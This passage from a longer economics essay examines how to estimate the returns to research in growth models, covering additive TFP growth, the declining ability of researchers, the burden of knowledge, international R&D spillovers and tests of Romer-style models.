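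Philippon also considers what would have happened if the US productivity boom of the 1930s, which followed the spread of electricity, had come twenty years earlier. TFP today would be 58% higher under exponential growth but only 10% higher under additive growth, and Philippon finds the first figure implausible. This is a good argument against φ = 1, but a weaker one against semi-endogenous models, where the benefit of a head start fades over time.

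The newest version of the case is statistically stronger. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, give the exponential model a 90% prior probability and update on how well each model forecasts US TFP ten years ahead. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not the Jones of the earlier sections.) The data up to 1960 are inconclusive, partly because the break around 1930 looks like acceleration. With later data, the additive model's weight rises close to 1. Data from most of the 23 countries also favour the additive model, while those from China, which had its own break around 1980, are ambiguous. Jones and his coauthors concede that they couldn't reject a model with a weaker upward curve than the exponential.

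Other economists have questioned what the good fit means. David Weil, quoted in the newspaper column *Here’s the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*, objected that one person's invention gives the next inventor a better lab, and that there is no reason to expect a fixed rate of invention when both the difficulty of the science and the amount of R&D vary. In the same column, Gregory Mankiw called the approach "clever" without fully endorsing it. A contributor to *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear*, a forum thread, cites a critique which found that exponentials fit longer periods better, and that the straight line's recent success has more to do with how each model treats random errors. The 2026 paper partly answers the point about random errors, since the additive model still does better when the comparison uses only the size of the forecast errors. The point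 about longer periods is harder to dismiss, because a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, looks a lot like a curve, and the additive model can't predict when the next break will come.

The more important problem for the estimates of β is that research effort has not been constant. If A rises by equal amounts, the flow of ideas dA/dt is constant, and the idea production function then requires

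φ·g_A + λ·g_I = 0

Callum Jones and colleagues suggest that φ is close to zero in the aggregate. Additive growth implies this only if research effort is constant or λ is close to zero. With the postwar US figures of 1.41% for g_A and 5.15% for g_I, φ is about −3.7 if λ = 1 and −1.2 if λ is a third. Research effort grew nearly 30-fold between 1948 and 2014, so if TFP rose in a straight line, each equal increase took nearly 30 times as much research by the end. Research productivity therefore still falls under additive growth, even though TFP growth doesn't slow.

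Philippon recognises that growing research effort is a problem for the model and mentions two possible explanations. Researchers might be spread over a growing number of products, which is the objection that led Bloom and colleagues to study single products. Or returns in idea production might diminish strongly, though accepting that explanation comes close to conceding that ideas are getting harder to find.

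Whether technology grows along a straight line also depends on the units used to measure it. Economists can write technology as a multiplier on output or on labour alone. If capital's share is a third, the labour multiplier equals the output multiplier raised to the power 1.5. Switching from the output multiplier to the labour multiplier keeps exponential growth exponential but turns a straight line into a curve. It also rescales β, so a β of 1.2 becomes 0.8 and φ moves from −0.2 to 0.2. Whether each new idea takes more research than the last can therefore depend on how economists write the production function.

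Erdil and colleagues give a practical test for choosing the scale. The equation suits a series if exponentially growing research effort should eventually make that series grow exponentially. If such effort would instead make the series grow linearly, as life expectancy has, the exponential of the series is a better candidate for A.

### The critique by Guzey and co-authors

In 2021 Alexey Guzey and co-authors criticised Bloom and colleagues for measuring technological progress with TFP and using exponential growth as the benchmark. The first criticism applies mainly to the aggregate result, since most of the individual case studies don't use TFP. Guzey and co-authors are right that the level of TFP is a poor measure of technology. The Penn World Table showed it falling in Italy and flat in Canada since the early 1970s, though neither country had lost technical knowledge. The criticism also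 makes the US β of 3.1 less certain. But adjusting for schooling or misallocation changes US TFP growth by a few tenths of a percentage point a year, far too little to offset a 23-fold rise in research effort.

The criticism of the benchmark is strongest for computer chips. Philippon notes that Guzey and co-authors find a large rise in the number of transistors added per researcher. On the figures in the previous section, chip density grew more than 3-million-fold from 1971 to 2014 while research effort grew 18-fold, so each unit of effort added nearly 200,000 times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971. But for the US economy, research productivity falls whether growth is measured in proportional or absolute terms.

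Single cases can also miss progress that comes from creating new categories of technology rather than improving existing ones, a point Guzey and Rischel raise in work discussed by the OECD review. Returns could fall in every established field while new fields kept the overall return steady. Aggregate TFP should include the new fields if statisticians measure their output properly.

The research series also has problems. Formal R&D is only a fraction of innovative activity, so if firms have moved informal tinkering into official R&D budgets, the data overstate the growth of effort in both the aggregate estimate and the firm samples. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide productivity growth by the number of researchers in the same year, although research adds to a stock of knowledge that pays off over many years and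 also depreciates. The delay matters little if effort has grown at a steady rate, because effort twenty years ago was growing just as fast, but it matters much more for a crop whose research budget has recently jumped. Depreciation is a particular problem in farming, where some research only replaces varieties that have lost their resistance to disease and so never shows up as higher yields.

### A rule for judging an output measure

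Call the measure X, and suppose that X = M·A^k, where M stands for everything other than ideas that affects it. Then

g_X = k·g_A + g_M

The growth rate of X equals the growth rate of ideas if k = 1 and M is constant. X must also cover the same ideas that the measured research is meant to produce. If k is another constant, r and β are still usable, but only in units of X. If M drifts, the shortcut estimate of r is off by g_M/g_I, the growth rate of M divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if M grows by 0.3% a year, the estimate is too high by 0.06 when research effort grows by 5% a year, and by 0.3 when effort grows by 1%.

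## Counting researchers and allowing for their ability

The growth of research effort is the denominator of r = g_A/g_I, so an error in counting effort matters as much as an error in measuring ideas. In the postwar US data, taking one percentage point a year off the growth of effort raises r from 0.27 to 0.34. Economists count effort in several ways, but none of the usual ones fully allows for changes in researchers' ability.

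### Who counts as a researcher

The oldest measure is the number of scientists and engineers working in R&D, which the US National Science Foundation collects from firms and which Charles Jones used in 1995 and 2002. It misses any research that firms don't report as R&D. Ekerdt and Wu point out that firms outside manufacturing account for only 30% of reported R&D, and that some companies that have grown rapidly, such as Walmart, report none. A retailer that finds a better way to run its warehouses has produced a nonrival idea, but the survey doesn't count the research behind it. If the survey missed a constant share of research, the measured growth rate of effort would be unaffected. But if research has shifted towards industries that report less of it, the survey understates that growth.

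Another approach is to use workers' own reports of what they do. In the National Survey of College Graduates, which began in 1993, American graduates report their main activity at work. Ekerdt and Wu count people as researchers if that activity is research or development and they work in science, engineering or a related occupation. Job titles alone would be a poor guide, because in a third of science and engineering occupations fewer than 40% of graduates mainly do research. This method can count researchers at firms that report no R&D, but it leaves out people without degrees, people who do research as a secondary part of their job, and inventive managers and founders in other occupations.

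To estimate the number of researchers back to 1960, Ekerdt and Wu use a survey to calculate the share of researchers in each occupation, then apply those shares to census data. If 60% of the chemists in the survey mainly do research, they count 60% of the chemists with degrees in the 1960 census as researchers. These shares barely changed between 2003 and 2021, but no survey can confirm that they were also stable before 1993.

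Bloom and colleagues' measure, research spending divided by the graduate wage, also misses whatever firms don't record as research. Since 1960 it has grown about as much as Ekerdt and Wu's headcount. That is a warning sign, because dividing by wages should adjust for ability and a headcount doesn't. (Every measure also needs a decision about which countries' researchers to include.)

### Why dividing by wages leaves the bias in

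Suppose a country has 100 researchers, each with an ability of 1, and employers pay $50,000 per unit of ability. The country spends $5 million on research, and dividing this by the average wage gives a measured effort of 100. It then expands to 200 researchers, and their average ability drops to 0.75. Spending rises to $7.5 million and the average wage falls to $37,500, so measured effort is 200, while true effort, the sum of the researchers' abilities, is 150.

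Dividing research spending by the average wage gives the number of researchers, without adjusting for their ability. The right divisor is the pay for one unit of ability, but calculating that from average wages requires knowing average ability.

Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average pay of male graduates. This adjusts for weaker hires when a single field expands, but not when the average ability of all graduates also falls. Ekerdt and Wu argue that this is mostly what happened in the United States.

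### Who goes into research

Their paper, forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, adds a model of career choice to the semi-endogenous growth model. People differ in a general ability that raises their earnings in any graduate job, and in their specific abilities at research and at other graduate work. They go to college if the expected gain is worth the cost, and then choose between research and other graduate jobs. Economists call this self-selection. When an occupation expands, its average ability falls if the new entrants are less able than the people already in it.

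Research can expand because more people go to college or because more graduates choose research. In the United States only the first happened. Graduates rose from 10.5% of the labour force in 1960 to 37% in 2017, while the share of graduates in research fell from 5.6% to about 3.7%. Together these changes raised researchers' share of the labour force from 0.6% to 1.4%, and their number about sixfold. (The July 2026 supplement counts more people as researchers. Its figures by gender and race imply a share of about 0.8% in 1960 and 2.2% in 2021.)

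If general ability follows a bell curve and the most able people go to college first, the top 10.5% are on average 1.73 standard deviations above the population mean, and the top 37% are on average 1.02 above it. Ekerdt and Wu use the spread of earnings to estimate how much productivity a standard deviation of ability is worth. When only a tenth of people go to college, graduates all have similarly high ability. As colleges draw from further down, graduates' earnings spread out, and they spread out more if ability varies a lot. Between 1960 and 2017, the variance of log earnings, which measures proportional spread, rose by 0.21 among researchers and 0.24 among other graduates. The model can match increases of that size only if differences in ability are large.

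To study the choice between research and other graduate work, Ekerdt and Wu follow the same people through the 2010, 2013 and 2015 surveys. They assume that people who switch were close to indifferent between the two. Researchers who left earned about 5% less than those who stayed, after adjusting for gender, race and ethnicity. Other graduates who switched into research earned about 13% more than those who didn't. So the borderline researcher is less able than the average researcher but more able than the average graduate in other work. The Current Population Survey, a separate government survey, shows the same pattern for science and engineering jobs.

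The 2024 draft estimates that the average ability of US researchers fell by 48.9% between 1960 and 2017. The July 2026 supplement estimates a fall of 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. Both are declines of about 1.2% a year. The expansion of college explains nearly all of the decline. Research also took a smaller share of graduates over time, which by itself slightly raised average ability, because borderline researchers went into other graduate work.

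The same trends appear abroad. In 18 OECD countries the number of researchers doubled between 1980 and 2010, while average TFP growth stayed around 1% a year until 2000 and then dropped. The share of graduates in research fell by about a fifth. Ekerdt and Wu don't estimate the change in researchers' ability for these countries, but the conditions for a decline were present.

### φ before and after the correction

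With steady growth and λ = 1, the corrected formula is

φ = 1 − (growth of researcher numbers + growth of average ability) / (growth of A)

Without any allowance for ability, the draft's headcount and TFP data give a φ of −0.8. To show the effect of the correction, Ekerdt and Wu use round figures, with TFP growing by 1.5% a year and the number of researchers by 2.6%. φ is then −0.72 before the correction and 0.07 after it. (The draft also describes the fall in ability as 0.86% a year, which is the total divided by 57 years. The compound rate of 1.2% is the one that gives 0.07.)

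With population growth of 1% a year, predicted long-run growth rises from 0.58% to 1.08% a year, a factor of 1.85. The change also matters for automated research, because r rises by the same factor. Research would then show a very slight standing-on-shoulders effect, where past discoveries make new ones easier, instead of mild fishing out, where they make new ones harder.

The size of the effect depends on which effort series is corrected. The 2.6% rate is hard to reconcile with the same draft's sixfold rise over 57 years, which works out to 3.1% a year. The table repeats the calculation with the 3.1% rate, and then with Bloom and colleagues' data for 1930–2015, assuming that ability fell by 1.2% a year throughout.

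| Data | φ before | φ after | Rise in predicted long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekerdt and Wu, researchers up 2.6% a year | −0.72 | 0.07 | 1.85-fold |
| Ekerdt and Wu, researchers up 3.1% a year | −1.1 | −0.3 | 1.6-fold |
| Bloom and colleagues, 1930–2015 | −2.1 | −1.4 | 1.3-fold |

The correction raises φ in every row but makes it positive only in the first. The corrected φ in the last row corresponds to a β of 2.4, close to the 2.5 that Bloom and colleagues got by assuming that wages grew one percentage point a year faster. Ekerdt and Wu provide evidence for an adjustment of about that size. Their claim that long-run growth prospects nearly double is less secure, because it depends on a slow-growing headcount.

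### How far to trust the estimate

Comparing people who switch with people who stay gives the most convincing evidence, but only about the choice between research and other graduate work, which contributes little to the result. For college, Ekerdt and Wu assume that more able people go first, and they infer how much more able from the widening of earnings. Plenty of other research supports the direction, but the size depends on attributing all of the widening to selection, as they acknowledge.

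Earnings also became more unequal among Americans without degrees, though by less, which suggests that forces other than selection were also at work. Ekerdt and Wu don't subtract that increase, because the spread among non-graduates seems to come mostly from things specific to their jobs. In a rough calculation with the draft's parameters, if selection caused only half of the widening among graduates, the fall in ability would be about 40% instead of 49%. A substantial correction would remain, but in the example with 2.6% headcount growth, φ would be −0.14 instead of positive, and predicted long-run growth would rise 1.5-fold.

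Ekerdt and Wu also compare their model with outside estimates. Carneiro and Lee estimated that the extra pay graduates earn would have been about 30% higher if graduates' average ability hadn't declined between 1960 and 2000. The model gives 32%. This is reassuring about the model's estimate of that decline, although both calculations infer ability from pay.

The model also assumes that abilities are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This works better here than the common alternatives because it lets the earnings data determine the strength of selection. With a Fréchet distribution, which many models of job choice use because it simplifies the algebra, a 1% rise in an occupation's rate of pay always lowers the average ability of its workers by 1%, whatever the data show. But the data on people switching jobs cover only 2010 to 2015, so the estimates for 1960,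 when far fewer people went to college, depend more on the assumed shape.

A less visible assumption is that general ability does not affect whether a graduate chooses research. Researchers then have the same average ability as graduates overall, and growth in the number of graduates lowers the average equally in both groups. If research mainly attracts the most able graduates, as competitive doctoral programmes might suggest, the average ability of researchers should have fallen by less than that of graduates.

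The most obvious objection is that many able people couldn't go to college in 1960 because of their sex or race, so expansion brought in talented people as well as less able ones. Ekerdt and Wu extend the model to allow for barriers that differ between groups. They also try the opposite extreme, assuming that there are no barriers and every gap between groups reflects ability, and find a fall of 53.1%, almost the same as the main estimate. A version that separates immigrants from people born in the United States gives a fall of 31.7% between 1970 and 2021, compared with 37.6% in the basic model. It also implies that the average immigrant is better at research than 95% of people born in the US, which Ekerdt and Wu rightly consider implausible. Neither extreme accounts for barriers within a group, such as low family income. If lack of money kept many able people out in 1960, the true fall was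 smaller.

### Pay as a guide to research ability

The spread of pay widened by a similar amount among researchers under 35, which suggests that it didn't widen only because older researchers were earning more from past discoveries. A more basic problem is that pay excludes most of the benefit other people get from an idea. If the best researchers' ideas are worth far more than their salaries suggest, the estimated spread of ability is too low. Suppose 100 researchers with an ability of 1 are joined by 100 whose pay implies an ability of 0.5, so that average ability falls to 0.75. If the newcomers' ideas are worth only a quarter as much as the original researchers' ideas, the average falls to 0.625.

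Evidence that doesn't use pay mostly also suggests that researchers' average ability has fallen. Two surveys, one starting in 1979 and the other in 1997, recorded young Americans' scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test. Those who became scientists and engineers had lower and more varied scores in the later survey than in the earlier one, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Ekerdt and Wu also cite Danish data in which the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after a 2002 policy expanded enrolment. This case is especially useful because the expansion came from a policy rather than a general rise in education.

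Yu, Marschke and colleagues studied 5.6 million biomedical articles and found that more able authors have longer publishing careers. They measured ability by publications instead of salaries, and their result fits the finding that people who leave research are less able than those who stay.

Patent data are harder to interpret. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations in their early careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the grant. Ekerdt and Wu warn that this could reflect differences in experience. It could also mean that equally able people now find it harder to reach the point where they can invent.

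### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, proposed that last explanation in *The Burden of Knowledge and the Death of the Renaissance Man* (2009). He argues that each generation of innovators has more to learn before it can add something new. People can study for longer, but someone who starts research at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of their research career. They can instead learn a narrower field, but then they need colleagues who know the rest. Either response reduces what one person can do alone.

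The theory predicts that, over time, inventors will be older when they make their first invention, more specialised, and more likely to work in teams. Benjamin Jones found all three trends in records of individual inventors. The same mechanism could explain why growth didn't speed up in the twentieth century despite a huge expansion of research. The trends support the mechanism, but they don't show how much of the decline in research productivity it caused. Larger teams, for example, could also result from cheaper communication.

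The burden depends on how much people already know, so it is part of φ. Suppose φ would be 0.5 if newcomers could learn everything instantly, but each researcher's capacity falls in proportion to A^(−0.3) because there is more to learn. An economist forecasting growth should then use a φ of 0.2. Removing the burden from the estimate, as Ekerdt and Wu remove selection, would make the forecast too optimistic.

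Selection depends on the share of people in research. If that share stops rising while the population grows by 1% a year, the number of researchers also grows by 1% a year, and they come from the same part of the ability distribution as before. Average ability stays at its new, lower level and stops reducing research productivity further. Duplication continues because it depends on the number of researchers, not their share of the workforce. The burden of knowledge also keeps growing as long as A does, unless people find faster ways to learn or new theories make old ones unnecessary.

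## Deciding which countries' researchers to count

Ideas cross borders, so a country's productivity can rise because of research done elsewhere. Dividing its TFP growth by the growth of its own research effort can therefore give a badly wrong r. *International R&D Spillovers and Institutions* (Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister, 2008) reports the growth of TFP and of the business R&D stock (past spending less depreciation) in 24 countries between 1971 and 2004. Dividing TFP growth by R&D stock growth for each country gives an r of 0.04 for Israel, 0.28 for the United States and 0.91 for the United Kingdom.

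It is hard to believe that research raises productivity twenty times as much in Britain as in Israel. Israel's R&D stock grew 53-fold from a low base while its TFP rose by 18%. Britain's stock less than doubled, but its TFP rose by 79%, presumably with a lot of help from foreign ideas.

Suppose every country draws on one world pool of research, which grows at 4% a year, and the true r is 0.3. TFP then grows at 1.2% a year everywhere. Dividing this by the growth of a country's own research gives an r of 0.6 if that research grows at 2% a year, and 0.15 if it grows at 8%. National figures therefore overstate r for countries whose research grows more slowly than the pool and understate it for those whose research grows faster.

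### How much research crosses borders

Economists use the term "spillovers" for the benefits of other people's research. Foster-McGregor and Mohnen (2023), in *The factors that shape a country's ability to benefit from international R&D*, distinguish two kinds. Knowledge spillovers are ideas that prove useful elsewhere, as when advances in semiconductors led to electronic journals and online hotel booking. Rent spillovers work through prices. If a chip becomes twice as good but competition stops its price from doubling, the firms that buy it become more productive without learning anything. Both kinds raise TFP, but only knowledge spillovers help researchers find new ideas.

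The standard way to measure spillovers comes from Coe and Helpman (1993), in *International R&D Spillovers*, which became a journal article in 1995. They used data on 22 countries from 1971 to 1990 to estimate

log F = a + b·log S_d + c·log S_f

where F is a country's TFP, S_d is its own R&D stock and S_f is a foreign R&D stock. The constant a differs between countries. To calculate S_f, they averaged the R&D stocks of the country's trading partners, weighting each partner by its share of the country's imports.

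Coe and Helpman found that b was 0.097 and c was 0.092, so a 1% rise in foreign R&D raised TFP by almost as much as a 1% rise in domestic R&D. In another version, the foreign effect depends on how much a country imports. A 1% rise in foreign R&D raises TFP by about 0.15% if imports equal half of GDP, but only 0.03% if they equal a tenth. They concluded that trading partners received about a quarter of the worldwide benefits of R&D in the seven largest economies.

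Wolfgang Keller reported in 1998 that randomly chosen weights explained TFP about as well as import weights, which would mean that trade mattered little. Coe and Hoffmaister replied that Keller's weights were so similar to one another that using them amounted to taking a simple average, and that truly random weights produced almost no spillovers.

Frank Lichtenberg and Bruno van Pottelsberghe found a different flaw in weighting foreign R&D by import shares. Suppose a country imports equal amounts from two neighbours, each with an R&D stock of 100, so the weighted average is 100. If the neighbours merge, the country has one trading partner with a stock of 200, and the average doubles although nobody has done any more research. They instead multiplied each partner's R&D by the fraction of that partner's output that it exports to the country, which gives the same total before and after the merger.

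Coe and colleagues later repeated the original analysis with data up to 2004. The foreign coefficient rose to 0.213, but fell to about 0.12 when they allowed for years of schooling. Import weights did somewhat better than a simple average, but the foreign R&D series are so similar that the comparison isn't very informative. Kao and colleagues had used a similar method on the original data and found no statistically significant foreign effect. Most of the evidence suggests that spillovers exist, but their estimated size depends heavily on the specification.

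The benefits of R&D also shrink with distance. In *Geographic Localization of International Technology Diffusion*, Keller (2002) estimated that they halve about every 1,200 kilometres. If that rate held at all distances, a country 6,000 kilometres away would get only about 3% of the benefit. But distance may mostly be a proxy for trade, foreign investment and language skills. In *The Geography and Channels of Diffusion at the World's Technology Frontier*, Keller (2001) attributed most of the differences in diffusion between pairs of countries to trade, and about 15% each to foreign investment and language skills. Together these three factors explained almost all of the distance effect.

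Keller also found that knowledge became considerably more global between 1970 and 1995, a change that a pool with fixed weights doesn't capture. Suppose there are 100 researchers at home and 100 abroad, and a foreign researcher is initially worth 0.3 of a domestic one. If better communication raises that to 0.6 over 25 years, the effective pool grows from 130 to 160, or 0.8% a year, even though the number of researchers stays the same. Ignoring this growth makes the estimate of r too high.

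### National patents and world knowledge

A country's TFP can rise when it adopts a foreign machine, even if its own researchers learn nothing. *The International Dynamics of R&D and Innovation* (Bottazzi and Peri 2005, a working paper published as an article in 2007) avoids this problem by measuring new ideas with patents. The data cover 1973 to 1999 for 15 OECD countries that did about 90% of the world's R&D. Bottazzi and Peri assign each US patent application to the country where its inventor lives, give more weight to patents with many early citations, and add them up into a stock of knowledge for each country that loses 10% of its value each year. Foreign knowledge is the simple sum of the other countries' stocks.

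They then estimate the long-run relation

log A = μ·log R + γ·log A_f

where A is a country's own stock of knowledge, R is its R&D employment and A_f is foreign knowledge. The coefficient μ looks like r, since it equals λ/(1 − φ), but it measures what happens when one country expands research while foreign knowledge stays fixed. If every country raises R&D employment by 1%, foreign knowledge rises too, and each country benefits from the others' discoveries. Call the eventual rise in every stock x%. Then x = μ + γ·x, so

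x = μ/(1 − γ)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published estimates.

| What the regression allows for | Own R&D, μ | Foreign knowledge, γ | Return when all countries expand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent differences between countries | 0.79 | 0.56 | 1.80 |
| Those, and a separate time trend for each country | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Permanent differences, and shocks common to all countries in a year | 0.74 | 0.28 | 1.02 |

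The world return is larger than the national return in every row, but it varies fivefold across the rows. Adding time trends removes steady growth from the comparison, including any that research caused, but without them the estimates may attribute to research a rise in patenting that had other causes. The three figures also can't replace an r based on TFP, because a 1% larger stock of patents need not raise TFP by 1%.

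Spillovers matter most for countries behind the frontier. Dropping the United States from the sample raises γ from 0.17 to 0.37 when country trends are included. For countries outside the seven largest economies, Bottazzi and Peri estimate that the effect of knowledge from those seven is about 0.75, while the effect of the smaller economies' own R&D is not significant. They find no benefit to the seven from knowledge produced in the smaller economies, and even a puzzling negative effect.

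A more recent paper, *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* by De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, isolates changes in US government funding. It finds that an unexpected increase in R&D funding equal to 1% of the federal R&D stock raises foreign TFP by about 1% after 12 years. The effect comes mostly from nondefence research and is concentrated outside the OECD. By the paper's rough calculation, the United States captures only about half of the productivity benefits of its public nondefence R&D.

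This foreign share is larger than the quarter that Coe and Helpman found, but their sample was almost entirely OECD countries, so it missed most of the places where the newer paper finds the effect. A 1% response is surprisingly large, since federal R&D is only part of world research. It would be easier to believe if the funding led to further research by firms or other governments. In any case, the result is strong evidence against measuring the effects of American research in America alone.

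### Why Jones counted five countries

*Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) takes the simplest approach to spillovers, assuming that an idea discovered anywhere is immediately available everywhere. US productivity in the model therefore depends on the world's research effort. Growth in India or Singapore likewise depends on the number of researchers in all the countries close enough to the technological frontier to contribute new ideas, not on either country's own population.

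For the data, Jones counted scientists and engineers in R&D in France, West Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The main reason was that figures for other countries were lacking before the 1980s. These five countries also did most of the world's research. Their combined number of researchers grew by 4.8% a year between 1950 and 1993, while US TFP grew by 1.46%, which gives an r of 0.30. (This is TFP as a multiplier on labour. As a multiplier on output it would have grown by about 0.97%, and r would be 0.20.)

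Regressions on the same data gave values of r from about 0.05 to 0.33. The φ of −19 that Ekerdt and Wu list comes from the bottom of this range, since 1 − 1/0.05 = −19. But Jones favoured a value of r that low only if the productivity slowdown was real and λ was about 0.25, which would make φ −4. The regression that sets λ to 1 gives an r of 0.18 and a φ of about −4.6, so these data don't plausibly support a φ of −19.

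### The same TFP growth with different pools

*Data Appendix for "Sources of U.S. Economic Growth"* (Jones 2000) gives the number of researchers in each of the five countries every year, which makes it possible to change the pool of researchers while keeping US TFP growth the same. The foreign figures before 1965 are partly guesswork, because Jones assumed that each country's research intensity, relative to the American level, was the same in 1950 as in 1965. The table therefore also shows the period from 1965, when US TFP grew by 1.0% a year.

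| Researchers counted | Growth 1950–93, % a year | r | Growth 1965–93, % a year | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2 | 0.35 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| Five leading economies | 4.8 | 0.30 | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| World (hypothetical) | 5.4 | 0.27 | 4.0 | 0.25 |

The world row assumes that the other countries had no researchers at the start of each period and a fifth of the world's total by 1993. This makes the pool grow as fast as it could with that final share, so r could be lower only if the final share was larger.

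Widening the pool lowers r here because the number of researchers grew faster in the other countries than in the United States. Japan went from about 35,000 researchers in 1950 to 527,000 in 1993, and the American share of the five-country total fell from 64% to 48%. If the number had grown more slowly in the added countries than in the United States, widening the pool would have raised r.

The starting year matters much more for the American figure than for the five-country one. US research intensity rose and then fell between 1955 and 1975 because of the space programme and a defence build-up, so a series that starts in 1965 starts near a peak. Combining five countries dampens such national swings, which is a practical reason to prefer the five-country figure even for someone who doubts that ideas spread instantly.

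The R&D stocks of Coe and colleagues allow a rough estimate of r for research across the whole OECD. Between 1971 and 2004, US TFP grew by 0.84% a year, the American R&D stock by 3.0% and the import-weighted stock of America's trading partners by 5.6%. This gives an r of 0.28 using only American R&D and 0.15 using only the partners' R&D. Combining the two stocks should give an r between these values. Coe and colleagues adjust spending for inflation rather than for researchers' wages, which makes all these estimates of r somewhat low.

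A headcount instead suggests a higher r. The number of researchers in the 18 OECD countries Ekerdt and Wu study doubled between 1980 and 2010, growing by 2.3% a year. With TFP growth of 1%, this would give an r of 0.43. But the number of researchers in the five leading economies grew by 3.5% a year from 1980 to 1993, so the higher r probably comes from the later years or a different definition of a researcher, not from adding countries.

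The choice of pool matters more for recent decades because of China. Suppose research elsewhere grows at 3% a year for 25 years, while Chinese research starts at 5% of the world total and grows at 10%. China ends up with 23% of the pool, and including it raises the pool's average growth from 3% to 3.9% a year. With TFP growth at 1%, that lowers r from 0.33 to 0.26. Part of the fall could be spurious, because the shortcut understates r when effort has recently sped up.

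Whichever pool of researchers an economist uses to estimate r, multiplying r by that pool's past growth gives the same past TFP growth. The choice matters for forecasts, where the pools may grow at different rates. If the number of American researchers stopped rising while the five-country total kept growing at 3% a year, the American estimate would imply that US TFP growth eventually falls to zero, and the five-country estimate would imply growth of 0.9% a year. A forecast has to use the same pool as the estimate of r.

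### Frontier countries and followers

A world pool of researchers is the sensible choice for studying growth at the technological frontier, because leading economies can't keep growing by copying others. However, counting every researcher equally includes people who mostly adapt existing technology, while a list of leading countries leaves out good researchers elsewhere and has to change as countries catch up. Changes in borders can also alter the count. In Jones's data, the number of German researchers rises from about 207,000 in 1990 to 242,000 in 1991, while total German employment jumps from 28 million to 37 million. This seems to be because reunification added East Germans to the data, though they were surely doing research before then.

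There is also no measure of the world's stock of ideas to compare with the number of researchers worldwide. Economists use US TFP instead, which is reasonable only while the United States stays close to the frontier.

A follower country needs a different equation, because it can grow by adopting ideas that are old elsewhere. One workable version is

g_A = θ·A^(−β)·P^λ + c·log(A_F/A)

where P is the country's own research effort plus a weighted sum of foreign effort, A_F is the level of technology at the frontier and c is the speed of catch-up. Suppose a country has half the frontier's technology, its TFP grows by 3.5% a year and c is 0.03. Catch-up then contributes 2.1 percentage points, leaving 1.4 for new ideas. Using the full 3.5% would make r two and a half times too large.

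Countries catch up at different speeds. Foster-McGregor and Mohnen name education, a country's own R&D and the removal of barriers to adopting technology as the main things that help it absorb foreign research. A country's own R&D therefore both produces new ideas and helps it learn existing ones, and these two effects are hard to separate in aggregate data. The evidence for a separate catch-up term is also mixed. Coe and colleagues included distance from the frontier in their regressions and found no robust effect, although their sample was mostly rich countries with little catching up to do.

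The weights in P are no more certain. Economists have based them on imports, exports, foreign investment, distance and similarity of technology, and no single measure has performed best in every comparison. The value of c matters at least as much as the weights. In the example above, lowering c from 0.03 to 0.02 attributes 2.1 points of growth to new ideas instead of 1.4, which raises r by half.

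## Testing growth models against long time series

Every estimate of r so far assumes that φ is below 1, because r has no finite value when φ = 1, as in Romer's model. Economists have used long series on growth and research to test whether φ = 1, and they still disagree about the results.

### The acceleration that never came

*Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) starts from the steadiness of American growth. Jones fits a straight line to the logarithm of US income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extends it to 1987, where it overshoots actual income by only about 5%. Growth averaged 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% afterwards. So either the things that determine long-run growth barely changed in a century, or their changes cancelled out. The steadiness is approximate, however, as Jones later put growth at 2.20% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and 1.74% after 1970.

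The number of scientists and engineers in US R&D rose from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Romer's model, where φ and λ are both 1, growth should therefore have risen about fivefold. But US and German TFP growth had no clear trend, and French and Japanese TFP growth fell. The prediction still fails if the four countries are treated as one economy, to allow for ideas crossing borders, because research effort rose in all of them.

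The statistics are imprecise because growth varies a lot from year to year. Average growth in 1950–87 was within a tenth of a percentage point of the 1880–1929 average, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 1.9. That interval is too wide to detect a small effect, but it excludes a fivefold rise from 1.8%, which would have added more than 7 points. A low λ would make the predicted rise smaller. With λ = 0.25, growth would rise only 1.5-fold (5^0.25). Even then, the 23-fold rise in effort that Bloom and colleagues measured since the 1930s should have more than doubled TFP growth, which instead fell by almost half.

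Jones runs the same test on an older class of models, in which a higher investment rate raises growth permanently. Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, investment in equipment rose from 4–5% of GDP to more than 7% in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, with no lasting rise in growth. Jones estimates that a permanent increase in investment raises growth for eight to ten years at most.

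Setting φ below 1 removes the failed prediction. The alternative is to keep φ = 1 and find something that offsets the rise in research effort. Jones thought it would take an "astonishing coincidence" for such changes to cancel out, but several economists soon proposed a reason they would.

### Spreading research over more products

Alwyn Young pointed out in 1998 that a larger economy has more products, so its researchers are spread more thinly across them. Peter Howitt, Pietro Peretto and others built growth models on this idea. Economists usually call these models Schumpeterian or fully endogenous, but "product-variety models" is a clearer name.

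Suppose an economy has 10 products and 1,000 researchers, so that 100 people work on each product and improve it by 2% a year. The population then doubles. Twice as many people can start firms with new products, so the economy now has 20 products and 2,000 researchers. Each product still has 100 researchers and improves by 2% a year. Research effort has doubled without raising growth, even though φ is 1 for every product.

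If the economy had instead doubled its researchers with the same population and number of products, each product would have had 200 researchers. With λ = 1, growth would have risen to 4% and stayed there. A lasting research subsidy can therefore raise long-run growth in a product-variety model, but not in a semi-endogenous one.

Both models are special cases of one equation:

g_A = θ·(I/Q)^λ·A^(φ − 1), with Q = L^κ

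where Q is the number of products, L is the size of the workforce and κ measures how fast products multiply as the workforce grows. (The original papers use β for κ.)

| Model | φ | κ | Long-run growth depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romer | 1 | 0 | the number of researchers |
| Semi-endogenous | below 1 | 0 | the growth of research effort |
| Product-variety | 1 | 1 | the share of workers in research |
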